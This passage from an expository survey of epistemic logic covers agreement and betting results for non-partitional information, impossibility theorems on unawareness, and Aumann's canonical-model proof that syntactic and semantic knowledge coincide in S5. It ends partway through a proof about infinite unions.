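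- At each state, the true proposition about a person's posterior probability gives the value obtained by conditioning the prior on the states possible for that person. If those states have prior probability zero, no such proposition is true.

If the posteriors for some proposition are then common knowledge, they are equal. The third and fourth hypotheses hold whenever there are finitely many states.

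The proof is simple when there are finitely many states and each has positive probability. Let C be the set of states reachable from the true state by moving repeatedly to a state that somebody considers possible. If it is common knowledge that Ann's posterior for an event is q, then her posterior is q at every state in C. We group the states in C by Ann's possibility set. By truth and positive introspection, a possibility set that contains no smaller one is exactly one group, so the event has probability q given that group. Any other possibility set consists of its own group and the groups of smaller possibility sets. The event has probability q given the whole set and given each of the smaller sets' groups, so by subtraction it also has probability q given the remaining group. Repeating this step for larger and larger sets shows that the event has probability q given every group, and therefore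 given C. The same argument shows that Bob's posterior equals the event's probability given C, so it is also q.

Watson's case shows why the missing inference does no harm here. Suppose he assigns some event probability q whether or not the dog barks. The event has probability q given {bark} and q given {bark, silent}, so it also has probability q given {silent}. Holmes, who notices the silence, would therefore assign it the same probability.

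Samet also weakens the truth axiom. Positive introspection and the other hypotheses are enough if the prior gives probability zero to the states where somebody "knows" something false, and if everyone considers at least one state possible at every state. Neither version assumes distribution or necessitation, but both still make the demanding assumption that people calculate their posteriors correctly from their possibility sets.

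### Speculation and consensus

With partitions, much the same argument rules out both disagreement about probabilities and betting. Geanakoplos found that when people can overlook things, one can be ruled out without the other.

Suppose two dogs guard a house and there are three states, a, b and c. One dog barks in states a and b, the other in b and c. Ann notices when a dog barks but not when one is silent, so the states she considers possible are P(a) = {a, b}, P(b) = {b} and P(c) = {b, c}. States a and c each have probability 2/7, and b has probability 3/7. Bob hears nothing. He offers Ann a bet in which she wins 1 in state b and loses 1 in a or c.

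At a, Ann thinks b is more likely than a by 3 to 2, so she accepts. The same goes for c, and at b she is certain to win. She therefore always bets, although on average she loses 4/7 − 3/7 = 1/7. Bob always gains that much on average, so he is happy to bet as well. This is an equilibrium, and since both always bet, it is common knowledge that they are betting. (There is another equilibrium in which neither bets.)

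Ann satisfies truth and positive introspection, so Samet's theorem applies to her. There is no contradiction, because it is common knowledge that she expects to gain but not how much, since she expects to gain 1/5 at a and c, and 1 at b. The subtraction in the proof works for equalities, such as "the probability is exactly q given each set", but not for inequalities. A bet can look profitable given {a, b}, given {b, c} and given {b}, and still be unprofitable overall, because adding the first two sets counts b twice.

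Geanakoplos turned this difference into exact conditions on possibility sets. A person's information is *balanced* if, for every self-evident event E, each possibility set can be given a weight so that the weights of the sets containing any given state add up to 1 if the state is in E and 0 if it is not. The information is *positively balanced* if this can be done without negative weights. Ann's information is balanced, with weights 1, −1 and 1 for {a, b}, {b} and {b, c}, but not positively balanced. Information is *nested* if, whenever two possibility sets overlap, one contains the other. The following conditions are for models with finitely many states, and all include truth.

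| What cannot happen | Condition on each person, besides truth |
|---|---|
| With a common prior, opinions are common knowledge but differ | Balanced |
| It is common knowledge that people are speculating | Positively balanced |
| People speculate in equilibrium | Positive introspection and nested |

Speculation here means betting that cannot benefit everyone. Each person has a safe action with a guaranteed average payoff, and no combination of strategies gives everyone at least that much unless they all play safe. The conditions are also necessary in the sense that if one person violates them, Geanakoplos can choose payoffs or probabilities, and information for the others, that make the result fail. In finite models, truth and positive introspection imply balance, so the condition for agreement is weaker than Samet's.

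Nested information doesn't prevent bets either if positive introspection fails. Suppose three states are equally likely, with P(a) = P(c) = {a, b, c} and P(b) = {b, c}. Bob offers Ann a bet in which she loses 2 at a or b and wins 3 at c. At b she expects to gain 1/2, and elsewhere she expects to lose, so she accepts only at b, where she always loses. Bob can safely offer the bet every time, though he doesn't know whether she will accept.

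Watson, by contrast, is safe from this kind of exploitation. His possibility sets in the two-state model are nested, and truth and positive introspection hold. If he is offered a bet that wins him 1 when the dog barks and loses him 2 when it is silent, with equal probabilities, he accepts at "bark" and declines at "silent", earning 1/2 on average. Geanakoplos proves that a person who meets these three conditions never does worse on average than with the information of any coarser partition, including no information at all. Watson can still do worse than Holmes, because he overlooks the dog's silence.

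Geanakoplos also shows that every such decision problem is equivalent to one with a partition and a mistaken prior. In Watson's case, we can describe each state by what the dog did and what Watson heard. When Watson hears nothing, he gives some weight to the dog having barked, although he would have heard it. He acts like someone who thinks he sometimes sleeps through barking. This is a good model of a person who infers too little from silence. But it is doubtful that it can also represent someone who has never thought of barking, because a person with a mistaken prior about barking still has the idea of it.

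### Unawareness as a failure of introspection

Several economists had hoped to represent unawareness by dropping negative introspection. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998), in *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness*, give the example of a man who contracts to have a house built and fails to foresee that city regulations may forbid his planned driveway. He doesn't know that they forbid it, but it would be absurd to say he knows that he doesn't know, so negative introspection must fail for him. But a failure of negative introspection doesn't necessarily represent this kind of unawareness.

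An earlier result had already cast doubt on the idea. *Awareness and partitional information structures* (Modica and Rustichini, 1994) defines a person as unaware of p if they do not know p and do not know that they do not know it. Under this definition, negative introspection means that everyone is aware of everything. The paper adds a symmetry axiom, that a person is aware of p exactly when they are aware of "not p". Modica and Rustichini recall in *Unawareness and Partitional Information Structures* (1999) that symmetry and the other S5 axioms then imply negative introspection, so no one is unaware of anything.

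One derivation runs as follows.

1. Nobody can know that they are unaware of p. They would then know that they do not know p, which makes them aware of it. This follows from the axioms, so by necessitation Watson knows that he does not know he is unaware of p. He is therefore aware of the proposition "Watson is unaware of p".
2. By symmetry, he is also aware of "Watson is aware of p". So either he knows that he is aware of p, or he knows that he does not know it.
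3. If he knows that he is aware of p, then he is aware of p, by truth.
4. By positive introspection, anyone who is aware of p knows that they are. So if he knew that he did not know he was aware of p, he could conclude that he was unaware of it. Step 1 rules that out.

Watson is therefore aware of every proposition p. The two-state dog model avoids this conclusion only because symmetry fails in it. At "silent", Watson counts as unaware of {bark}. But he counts as aware of {silent}, because he knows that he never knows it. It is hard to see how anyone could have the idea of a dog not barking without the idea of a dog barking.

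Dekel and colleagues did not find symmetry essential, and they thought the 1994 definition covered too few levels of knowledge, as the same model shows. At both states, Watson does not know that he does not know that the dog barked. The event "Watson does not know that he does not know that the dog barked" is therefore Ω, which he knows. A person who has never thought of barking should not have this third-level knowledge about it.

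They considered instead a Watson who is ignorant at every level. In their example, a dog barks if a man intrudes (state a), a cat howls if a dog intrudes (state b), and nothing happens if nobody intrudes (state c). Watson notices noises but not silence, so P(a) = {a}, P(b) = {b} and P(c) = {a, b, c}. At c he does not know {a}, does not know that he does not know it, and so on without end. If this is what unawareness means, the event that he is unaware of {a} is {c}. Yet he knows that he does not know {c}, so he is aware of {c}, which means he is aware of being unaware of the human intruder.

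### The impossibility theorem

Dekel and colleagues then gave up defining unawareness through knowledge. They allowed any operator U that assigns to each event E the event U(E), "the person is unaware of E", as long as it meets three conditions:

- Plausibility: U(E) ⊆ not K(E) ∩ not K(not K(E)). Whoever is unaware of E does not know E and does not know that they do not know it.
- KU introspection: K(U(E)) = ∅. Nobody knows that they are unaware of a specific event. (They may know that there is something they are unaware of.)
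- AU introspection: U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)). Whoever is unaware of E is also unaware of being unaware of it.

The proof takes a few lines.

1. By AU introspection, U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)).
2. By plausibility, applied to the event U(E), U(U(E)) ⊆ not K(not K(U(E))).
3. By KU introspection, K(U(E)) is empty, so not K(U(E)) is Ω.
4. Putting these together, U(E) ⊆ not K(Ω).

So a person who is unaware of anything fails to know Ω. Under necessitation, everyone always knows Ω, so nobody is ever unaware of anything, and U(E) is empty for every E. Suppose instead that knowledge satisfies monotonicity, the condition that whoever knows an event also knows every event that contains it. Since Ω contains every event, anyone who knows any event also knows Ω, so a person who is unaware of even one event knows nothing.

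The trouble arises because these models identify a proposition with the set of states where it is true. "Watson does not know that he is unaware of the intruder" is true at every state, so it is the event Ω. "It is raining or it is not raining" is the same event. An unaware Watson might know the fact about the rain without being able to consider the one about the intruder, but K gives the same result for both. Necessitation and monotonicity hold in any model with possibility sets. The proof does not use the truth axiom or either introspection axiom for knowledge, so dropping negative introspection could not have helped.

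One can abandon possibility sets and choose a K that violates necessitation and monotonicity. Dekel and colleagues give a three-state example in which a person is unaware of some events, aware of others, and still knows something. They reject it because it violates weak necessitation, their condition that if Watson is aware of a proposition, he should at least know that it implies itself. In terms of events, this means ¬U(E) ⊆ K(Ω). Since U(F) ⊆ ¬K(Ω) for every F, the condition implies that anyone unaware of one event is unaware of all events and, by plausibility, knows none.

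Rathke (2023), in *On the state-space model of unawareness*, argues that necessitation cannot be used to refute the model, because an unaware person violates it. Dropping necessitation does avoid the first theorem's result. But any revision that keeps the three conditions on unawareness must also drop weak necessitation, or the person will be unaware of everything.

Fritz and Lederman (2015) make a better objection in *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness*. The proof requires the three conditions at every state, but some states are in the model only to represent what Watson considers possible. For Watson not to know that he doesn't know he is unaware of E, he must consider possible a state in which he does know he is unaware of E. KU introspection has to fail at that state, but that is no reason to reject it at the states the model is meant to describe. Fritz and Lederman construct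 a three-state model in which necessitation holds everywhere, the three conditions hold at the state of interest, and the person there is unaware of something.

They also prove an impossibility result that needs assumptions at only one state. Suppose that whoever is aware of "not p" is aware of p, and that whoever is aware of "p and q" is aware of both. If Ann is aware of some event E, she is aware of Ω, because E is the same set as E ∩ Ω. She is then also aware of ∅, because Ω is the complement of ∅. For any event F, ∅ is the same set as ∅ ∩ F, so she is aware of F.

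The weak point is the assumption that someone aware of "A and B" is aware of both A and B. Holliday (2024), in *A partial-state space model of unawareness*, argues that this is reasonable for sentences but not for events. Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium, so the event that Ann and Bob play a Nash equilibrium is the same set of states as the event that they play a Nash equilibrium and a correlated equilibrium. But someone can know the concept of Nash equilibrium without ever having heard of correlated equilibrium.

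These replies show that the title of the 1998 paper is too strong, since a set of ordinary states can represent some kinds of unawareness. But they do not restore the idea that failures of negative introspection represent unawareness. Fritz and Lederman add a separate awareness operator to the model, and so does Holliday, who objects to defining awareness through knowledge. An investor may be convinced that he knows a firm is profitable when it is a fraud. Negative introspection fails for such a false belief, so the 1994 definition counts him as unaware of the firm's profitability, even though he thinks about it constantly.

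Fritz and Lederman distinguish failing to attend to something from lacking the concepts to think of it. Doyle's dog is probably an example of the first, since the inspector understands Holmes at once when he mentions the dog. Possibility sets without negative introspection can describe such a lapse of attention, and the results on agreement and betting show that its effects are often limited. Describing a person who lacks the concept requires a different model. Dekel and colleagues suggest adding states as the person sees them, in which some propositions are neither true nor false. Later models with several vocabularies develop this idea. Modica and Rustichini instead restrict inference. In their approach, a person who knows p does not necessarily know "p or q", because they may never have thought of q.

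## Aumann's states built from sentences and the proof of equivalence (1989–1999)

A state should describe everything, including what Ann and Bob know, but the states in the coin model, h and t, are only labels. Aumann fixed this by making the description itself the state. Each of his states is a list of formulas, and a formula is true at a state if it is on the list. Samet's states were also lists of what is true, but they did not have to obey the rules of logic. Because Aumann required his lists to obey these rules, he could prove that a person knows something according to the lists exactly when they know it according to the partitions.

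The proof circulated for ten years before it reached a journal. Aumann (1995) reissued the notes as a discussion paper, *Interactive Epistemology*, which ended with an application to probabilistic beliefs. The *International Journal of Game Theory* published the part about knowledge in August 1999. In both abstracts, Aumann calls the syntactic and semantic approaches "in a sense equivalent".

### States, cells and the canonical model

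Fix the letters and the people. A list is any set of formulas, finite or infinite. A state is a list with four properties:

- It is closed under deduction. If f and "if f then g" are on it, so is g.
- It is coherent. It never contains both f and not f.
- It is complete. For every formula f, it contains f or it contains not f.
- It contains all tautologies.

The S5 axioms count as tautologies, so every state contains "if k_Ann h, then h", k_Ann(h or not h), and infinitely many other tautologies.

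Closure under deduction covers only the step from f and "if f then g" to g. The lists are not closed under necessitation, which applies only to tautologies. *Completeness and Complexity*, the next chapter of the textbook by Fagin, Halpern, Moses and Vardi, includes a related warning that the deduction theorem of ordinary logic fails if necessitation applies to premises. Under that theorem, if g follows from the premise f, then "if f then g" is derivable without premises.

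Two states are in the same cell of person i's partition when they contain exactly the same formulas beginning with k_i. This gives a partition whatever the axioms are, because containing the same formulas of some kind is always an equivalence relation. The S5 axioms, which were needed to produce a partition from an operator, are needed here to guarantee that the operator K_i defined by the cells matches the k_i on the lists.

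All these states together, with these partitions, form the canonical model. A letter is true at the states whose lists contain it.

### One person and one letter

With one person and one letter x, there are only four states. Each is an infinite list, but three entries determine the rest:

| State | x | k x | k not x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | no |
| 2 | no | no | yes |
| 3 | yes | no | no |
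| 4 | no | no | no |

No other combination is possible, because by the truth axiom a list that contains k x must also contain x, and a list that contains k not x must also contain not x.

These entries settle every other formula. The argument starts with a formula k f in which f contains no k. Such an f is logically equivalent to x, to not x, to something always true or to something always false. In the first two cases, the table gives the answer. In the third, k f is a tautology, and in the fourth, the truth axiom rules out k f.

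If one k lies inside another, we can remove the inner one. A person who knows f knows that they know it, and a person who does not know f knows that they do not. Inside the outer k, we can therefore replace "k f" with something always true in the first case and something always false in the second. For example, k(x or k x) is equivalent to k x. If k x is on the list, the person knows that k x is true, so k(x or k x) is on the list too. If k x is not on the list, the person knows that k x is false, so knowing "x or k x" would require knowing x, which they do not. Repeating this step reduces every formula that begins with k to a combination of k x and k not x.

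States 3 and 4 agree in the last two columns, so they contain the same formulas beginning with k. The cells are therefore {1}, {2} and {3, 4}. If x stands for "the coin shows heads", this is Bob's half of the model in which he may have peeked. State 1 is h1, state 2 is t1, and states 3 and 4 are h0 and t0, where he did not look. In that model the modeler had to invent the four states and sort them into cells, whereas here both the states and the cells follow from the letter x and the axioms.

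We can now compare K, which we compute from the cells, with k, which we read off the lists:

| Formula f | States containing f | K of that event | States containing k f |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | {1, 3} | {1} | {1} |
| not k x | {2, 3, 4} | {2, 3, 4} | {2, 3, 4} |
| if x then k x | {1, 2, 4} | {1, 2} | {1, 2} |

In the last row, K leaves out states 3 and 4 because their cell, {3, 4}, is not inside {1, 2, 4}. In terms of the lists, someone who does not know x knows that k x is false, so for them "if x then k x" amounts to not x, which they know at state 2 but not at 3 or 4.

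### Counting the states for more letters

The same reasoning gives the number of states for one person and any finite number r of letters. There are 2^r assignments, or ways to make the letters true or false. A state is determined by which assignment is the actual one and which assignments the person cannot rule out. The assignments the person cannot rule out settle every formula k f in which f contains no k, because the person knows f exactly when f is true under all of them. Introspection then settles the nested formulas, as before.

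By the truth axiom, nobody can rule out the actual assignment. Each of the other 2^r − 1 assignments may be ruled out or not, independently of the rest. So for each actual assignment there are 2^(2^r − 1) possibilities for what the person knows, and the number of states is

2^r × 2^(2^r − 1).

This gives 2 × 2 = 4 states for one letter (r = 1), 4 × 8 = 32 for two, 1,024 for three, and 524,288 for four. Each nonempty set of assignments has one cell, so there are 2^(2^r) − 1 cells, or 15 for two letters. Suppose the two letters describe two coins, and someone knows only that both show the same face. The cell for this knowledge has two states, one with two heads and one with two tails.

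A more general result in *Completeness and Complexity* underlies this count. For any state of any one-person partition model, there is a model with a single cell that has a state at which exactly the same formulas are true. What the person would know in the other cells makes no difference, since they can rule those cells out and know that they can.

This simplification fails for two people. Ann might not know what Bob knows, so we can't remove the inner operator from k_Ann k_Bob x, and each further layer can add information. Halpern (2015) points out in *Why Bother With Syntax?* that the canonical model is then uncountable. We therefore need a proof to show that K_i and k_i agree, because we can no longer check a table.

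### Matching formulas with events

For a formula f, let E_f be the event consisting of all states that contain f. Aumann's result 8.3 is that the logical words match the operations on sets:

- E_(not f) is the complement of E_f.
- E_(f or g) is the union of E_f and E_g.
- E_(f and g) is their intersection.

The first line restates coherence and completeness, since every state contains exactly one of f and not f. For the second, suppose a state contains f. The state also contains "if f, then f or g", because it is a tautology, so by closure it contains "f or g". The same argument applies if the state contains g. Conversely, suppose a state contains "f or g" but neither f nor g. By completeness it contains not f and not g. But g follows from "f or g" and not f, so by closure the state also contains g, which makes it incoherent. The third line follows from the other two, because "f and g" is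 short for "not (not f or not g)".

To prove the next result, we need a way to produce states. A list is consistent if we cannot derive both f and not f, for any f, from its members and the tautologies. As before, the only step allowed is from f and "if f then g" to g. With this restriction, the deduction theorem holds, so if adding g to a list makes it inconsistent, not g already follows from the list. In 8.7, Aumann shows that every consistent list is part of some state. Let L be a consistent list.

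1. Formulas are finite strings, so we can arrange all of them in a sequence g1, g2, g3 and so on.
2. Go through the sequence. Add each formula to the list if the result is still consistent, and skip it otherwise.
3. Let ω be L together with everything added along the way. A derivation of a contradiction from ω would use only finitely many formulas. All of them would already be on the list at some stage, and the list is consistent at every stage. So ω is consistent, and therefore coherent.
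4. If g is missing from ω, adding it would have caused a contradiction, so not g follows from ω. If not g were missing too, "not not g" would also follow, and ω would be inconsistent. So ω is complete.
5. If g follows from ω, then not g is not in ω, and by completeness g is. This gives closure, and it puts all the tautologies in ω.

The resulting state may depend on the order of the formulas. Consider the case of one person and a starting list that contains only x. If k x comes up before any formula that conflicts with it, the procedure adds it and ends in state 1. If "not k x" comes up first, the procedure ends in state 3. Both states contain x, so x alone does not determine which one results.

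The sequence in step 1 requires that there be at most countably many letters. According to *Completeness and Complexity*, this restriction only simplifies the proof, and the general statement is a standard result, Lindenbaum's theorem.

We can now prove 8.5, which says that E_f lies inside E_g exactly when "if f then g" is a tautology. If it is a tautology, every state contains it, so by closure every state that contains f also contains g. If it is not, then f and "not g" are consistent, so by 8.7 some state contains both. This state is in E_f but not in E_g. Taking f to be a tautology shows that E_g is the set of all states exactly when g is a tautology.

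### Why K_i and k_i agree

The hardest part is 8.4, K_i(E_f) = E_(k_i f), where the partition determines what person i knows on the left side and the lists determine it on the right.

To prove one direction, suppose that ω contains k_i f, and let ω′ be any state in the same cell. Then ω′ also contains k_i f, by the definition of the cells. It contains "if k_i f, then f" by the truth axiom, so it contains f by closure. The whole cell therefore lies inside E_f, which means that ω is in K_i(E_f).

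For the other direction, suppose that ω does not contain k_i f. We have to find a state in the same cell that does not contain f. Let M be the list of every formula in ω that begins with "k_i", every formula in ω that begins with "not k_i", and the formula "not f". The main task is to show that M is consistent.

1. Suppose it is not. Derivations are finite, so finitely many members of M are enough for a contradiction. Leave out not f and call the others a1, ..., am. Each of them begins with k_i or with "not k_i".
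2. Since a1, ..., am contradict not f, the formula "if a1, then if a2, then ... if am, then f" is a tautology.
3. By necessitation, so is k_i("if a1, then if a2, then ... if am, then f").
4. Distribution lets us peel off the conditions one at a time. We get the tautology "if k_i a1, then if k_i a2, then ... if k_i am, then k_i f".
5. ω contains each of these k_i a's. If a1 is k_i g, then k_i k_i g is in ω by positive introspection. If a1 is "not k_i g", then k_i not k_i g is in ω by negative introspection.
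6. By closure, ω contains k_i f. But we assumed that it does not.

So M is consistent, and by 8.7 some state ω′ contains all of it. ω′ contains every formula in ω that begins with k_i, and no others of that form. If k_i g is not in ω, then "not k_i g" is in ω, hence in M and in ω′, and because ω′ is coherent, it does not contain k_i g. So ω′ is in the same cell as ω. Since ω′ contains "not f", the cell does not lie inside E_f, and ω is not in K_i(E_f).

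In the four-state model, let ω be state 3 and f be x. M contains every sentence in state 3 about what the person knows or does not know, together with not x. State 4 is the only state that contains all of these sentences, so under K, the person does not know x at state 3.

The example of Dr. Watson, who hears the dog bark but does not notice when it is silent, shows what goes wrong without negative introspection. Let p stand for "the dog barked". When the dog is silent, Watson knows neither p nor not p, but he does know "if p then k p", since he would have heard a bark. The cell containing his list consists of all lists that have the same k-formulas and satisfy the other S5 axioms. Each of these lists contains k(if p then k p), and so by the truth axiom "if p then k p". None contains k p, so each contains not p. The whole cell therefore lies inside E_(not p), so according to K, Watson knows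 that the dog was silent, even though "k not p" is missing from his list.

In the proof, this failure appears at step 5. The formulas "if p then k p" and "not k p" together imply "not p". Watson knows the first formula. The second is true of him, but he does not know it, so we cannot derive "k not p" by necessitation and distribution. Without positive introspection, step 5 would fail for the formulas that begin with k_i.

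Logicians usually arrange the proof differently. In *Completeness and Complexity*, a state W is possible for person i from a state V when W contains every f such that V contains k_i f. With this definition, distribution and necessitation are enough to make possibility agree with the lists, but truth and introspection are needed to make it an equivalence relation. For S5, this definition and Aumann's give the same cells. For a weaker logic such as Watson's, only the textbook's definition still represents knowledge correctly, though the possible states no longer form a partition. Aumann's definition always produces a partition, but it represents knowledge correctly only because of the S5 axioms.

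In the four-state model, no other partition satisfies 8.4. Each of the sixteen events is E_f for some formula f (for instance, {4} is the event for "not x, and not k not x"), so k determines K, and K determines its partition. But *How canonical is the canonical model?* (1999), published in the same journal issue as Aumann's paper, shows that with several people, many other partitions of the same states also fit the formulas.

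### From the canonical model to all models

Economists normally use a much smaller model than the one described so far, with a few states chosen for the problem at hand. It has a set of states, a partition for each person and an event for each letter. We find the event for any formula by working outward from its letters, taking complements for "not", taking unions for "or" and applying K_i for k_i. A formula is true at the states in its event.

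In the canonical model, this procedure makes a formula true at a state exactly when the formula is on that state's list. The event for a letter is the set of states that contain it. By 8.3 and 8.4, if the procedure gives E_f and E_g for two formulas f and g, it also gives the right events for "not f", "f or g" and k_i f. Every formula is finite, so these steps reach all of them.

A list of formulas has a model if some model has a state at which every formula on the list is true. Aumann proves in 9.2 that a list is consistent exactly when it has a model. If the list is consistent, then by 8.7 it can be extended to a state of the canonical model, and every formula on the list is true at that state. Conversely, the axioms are true at every state of every partition model, and anything deduced from formulas true at a state is also true there. No state makes both f and not f true, so a list with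 a model cannot lead to a contradiction.

This implies result 9.4, that a formula is a tautology exactly when it is true at every state of every model. Tautologies are true at every state for the reason just given. If f is not a tautology, the list containing only the formula "not f" is consistent, so it has a model, and f is false at some state of that model.

The easier half of this result is why the coin model shows that k_Bob h does not follow from the premises about the coin. The harder half, completeness, guarantees that every formula without a derivation has such a counterexample, a model with a state at which the formula is false.

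Completeness also saves work in the other direction, because it lets us show that a derivation exists without finding it. In *Completeness and Complexity*, the derivation of "if Ann knows p and q, then Ann knows p" takes six lines, some of them hard to read. With cells, we only need to observe that a cell inside both E and F is inside E. This holds in every model, so by 9.4 a derivation exists. Halpern considers such semantic proofs far easier than derivations, although he wrote his paper to defend the use of formulas.

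The result about lists is a little stronger than the one about single formulas, because a list can be infinite. Any contradiction derived from a list would use only finitely many of its formulas. So if every finite part of an infinite list has a model, the whole list has one too, even if the finite parts have different models.

Little of this logic was new in 1989. Kripke had already proved completeness for S5 by searching for a counterexample to one formula at a time. The technique of building a single model for all formulas out of maximal consistent lists dates from the 1960s. *Completeness and Complexity* credits it to David Makinson and David Kaplan, both in 1966, and to John Lemmon and Dana Scott, who all seem to have found it independently. But Aumann offered economists an account of where the states and partitions in their models could come from. Halpern sees much the same approach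 in the work of Aviad Heifetz and Samet, who in 1998 constructed a space containing every possible type of player, where a type describes a player's beliefs about the world and about the other players' types.

The argument is also short enough to check by computer. Bentzen (2019), in *A Henkin-style completeness proof for the modal logic S5*, did so in the proof checker Lean for the version with a single knowledge operator. The code runs to about 1,500 lines, two thirds of them for the completeness proof.

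### What is equivalent to what

The equivalence covers only events of a certain kind, and events correspond to formulas only after we group together all formulas that S5 proves equivalent. By 8.5, f and g have the same event whenever each follows from the other. Halpern's example is p and "(p and q) or (p and not q)". A real person might accept the first and be puzzled by the second, but in S5 k_i p and k_i("(p and q) or (p and not q)") are also provably equivalent. We can model someone who knows one and not the other only with formulas.

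Among events, the correspondence covers only syntactic events, those consisting of exactly the states at which some one formula is true. Even a finite model can have other events, and an S5 axiom can hold for every formula but fail for one of these. *Completeness and Complexity* gives an example with two states, s and t, where the letter p is true at both and the person considers only t possible from either. The same formulas are true at s as at t, so every S5 axiom is true at both. But s is not possible from itself, so the person's information is not a partition. At s the person "knows" the event {t}, which does not obtain there. No formula expresses {t}, so this mistake does not violate the truth axiom for formulas. It does violate the truth axiom for events, which is why Aumann's earlier derivation of a partition needed an operator defined on every set of states.

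By Theorem 9.4, the formulas true throughout all partition models are the ones provable in S5. It does not follow that every model in which the S5 axioms are true has partitions.

The theorem is also about all models together because an event belongs to one model, while a formula can be true or false in any of them. Halpern gives the example of two models with the same states but different partitions. "Player 1 is rational" may correspond to one set of states in the first model and a different set in the second. The sets alone don't show that they represent the same claim, so a formula is needed to express this.

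The two notions can give different answers when someone describes a situation in words and an analyst then picks a model for it. Suppose all we are told is x, that the coin shows heads. This description is consistent, so by 9.2 it has a model, and in fact it has many. In the four-state model, x is true at states 1 and 3. At state 1 the person knows that the coin shows heads, and at state 3 they do not. Neither follows from x, but any state we choose will settle the question, since every state is complete. The formulas that follow from x are those true at every state, in every model, where x is true. By the theorem, these are exactly the formulas derivable from x. The theorem does not imply that there is a single model and state at which those formulas, and no others, are true.

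## Events that no finite sentence expresses (1996–2010)

Aumann's theorem assigns an event to every formula, but some events may have no formula. With one person and finitely many letters, every event has one, because the canonical model is finite and each state has a formula true only there. With two people, even a single letter produces infinitely many states. There are only countably many formulas, but an infinite set has uncountably many subsets, so most events in the two-person model have no formula.

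### Knowing that and knowing whether

One way to see how large the model is would be to build lists of statements about who knows what. Each list starts with x. The second entry is either "Adam knows that x" or its denial, the third is either "Eve knows the second entry" or its denial, and later entries continue to alternate between Adam and Eve. Each step doubles the number of possible lists. If all of them were consistent, the infinite lists alone would give as many states as there are points on a line, a number known as the continuum.

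They are not all consistent. Hart, Heifetz and Samet (1996), in *"Knowing Whether," "Knowing That," and The Cardinality of State Spaces*, give a list of five entries that contradicts itself:

1. x
2. k_Adam x
3. not k_Eve k_Adam x
4. not k_Adam not k_Eve k_Adam x
5. k_Eve not k_Adam not k_Eve k_Adam x

In their story, x means that Godot has telephoned. Adam takes the call alone and leaves Eve a message, which she does not check, so the first three entries are true. Adam doesn't know that she hasn't checked, so the fourth is true too. Someone then tells Eve that the fourth entry is true, which makes the fifth true. But Eve can reason that if Adam had not taken the call, he would have known that he hadn't, and so he would have known that she couldn't know he had. That would make the fourth entry false, so Adam must have taken the call. Eve now knows that he did, which contradicts the third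 entry.

Hart and colleagues avoid these hidden connections by using the operator "knows whether" instead of "knows that". Ann knows whether x if she knows that x or knows that not x. Each operator can define the other, since Ann knows that x exactly when x is true and she knows whether x. But knowing whether f is the same as knowing whether not f, so a no at one step doesn't change the next question. The questions are then whether x is true, whether Ann knows whether x, whether Bob knows whether Ann knows whether x, and so on, together with the matching sequence that begins with whether Bob knows whether x. Every pattern of yes and no answers to these questions is consistent.

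### States made of binary digits

The proof is a model whose states are made up of the answers. A state consists of one digit for x (1 if it is true, 0 if not), an infinite string of digits a1, a2, a3, ... for Ann, and another, b1, b2, b3, ..., for Bob. Every combination is a state. Ann's string is her type, and she knows all of it. If a1 is 1, she also knows the digit for x. If a2 is 1, she knows b1; if a3 is 1, she knows b2; and so on. Two states are in the same cell for Ann when they agree on everything she knows under these rules. Bob's cells follow the same rules with the roles reversed.

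We can check that the digits record the answers to the questions. The digit a1 is 1 exactly when Ann knows whether x, and likewise for b1 and Bob. If a2 is 1, all the states in Ann's cell have the same b1, so she knows whether Bob knows whether x. If a2 is 0, changing only b1 gives a different state in the same cell, so she does not know. The same argument works for every later digit, because each one records whether its owner knows the other person's previous digit.

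The earlier coin models reappear here as a handful of states:

| Situation | Ann's digits | Bob's digits |
|---|---|---|
| It is common knowledge that Ann has looked and Bob has not | 1 1 1 1 ... | 0 1 1 1 ... |
| Bob might have peeked, but did not | 1 0 1 1 ... | 0 1 1 1 ... |
| Bob might have peeked, and did | 1 0 1 1 ... | 1 1 1 1 ... |

Each row stands for two states, heads and tails. In the last two rows, Ann's second digit is 0 because she can't tell whether Bob knows how the coin landed.

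There is a continuum of infinite strings of digits, and any two states in the model differ in some formula, so the canonical model has at least a continuum of states. It cannot have more, because each state is a set of formulas, and the formulas are countable, so they have only a continuum of subsets. Aumann had obtained the same number in 1989 with a more complicated argument.

*How canonical is the canonical model?* points out that the digits leave out part of the canonical model. Suppose Ann knows that Bob peeked if and only if the coin showed heads, but does not know whether he peeked. Her first two digits are both 0. In the digit model, someone with those digits considers it possible that the coin showed heads or tails and that Bob peeked or did not, in all four combinations, so the model omits Ann's knowledge of the connection.

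Hart and colleagues note that there are only countably many finite names, so no language can name every state in a model with a continuum of states. They conclude that when we say people "know" such a model, we can't mean that they could talk about every state in it.

The continuum depends on what people know about each other's ignorance. Suppose we record only which strings such as "Ann knows that Bob knows that Ann knows x" are true. If that string is true, so are the shorter strings "Ann knows that Bob knows x" and "Bob knows that Ann knows x". So with two people, either there are true strings of every length, or there is a longest length at which one or both of the two possible strings are true. That leaves countably many cases. Parikh proves in *Levels of Knowledge, Games, and Group Action* that the cases are countable for any finite number of people. Klein and Pacuit (2013) report in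 *Levels of Knowledge and Belief* that allowing "and" in the strings leaves the number countable, while allowing "not" makes it uncountable. With belief in place of knowledge, even strings without "and" or "not" give uncountably many cases, because Ann can believe that Bob believes x when he doesn't, so a longer string can be true when a shorter one is false.

### Which events have no formula

The depth of a formula is the largest number of knowledge operators nested inside one another in it. In the digit model, the truth of a formula of depth n depends only on x and the first n digits of each string. So no formula expresses an event that depends on a whole string, such as the event that Bob's digits are all the same from some point on.

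The two states of the original coin model form an event of this kind. Their digits are in the first row of the table. Any formula of depth 10 that is true at these states is also true at states that match them for ten digits and then differ. The same holds at every depth, so no formula is true at these two states and nowhere else. In English we would say that it is common knowledge that Ann has looked and Bob has not, but expressing this in the language of S5 takes an infinite list of formulas.

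### Knowing an infinite union

Aumann's Proposition 10.1 shows how the missing formulas affect what people know. Let f1, f2, f3, ... be an infinite sequence of formulas, and suppose that at a state ω of the canonical model, person i knows the event that at least one of them is true (the union of their events). Then for some n, person i knows "f1 or f2 or ... or fn" at ω.

1. Suppose instead that i knows none of these finite disjunctions at ω. Let L be the list of all formulas in ω that begin with k_i or with "not k_i".
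2. For each n, L is consistent with "not f1", ..., "not fn". The proof that K_i and k_i agree already established this, because it showed that L is consistent with the negation of any formula that i does not know.
3. L is therefore consistent with all the formulas "not f1", "not f2", ... at once, since a derivation of a contradiction would use only finitely many of them.
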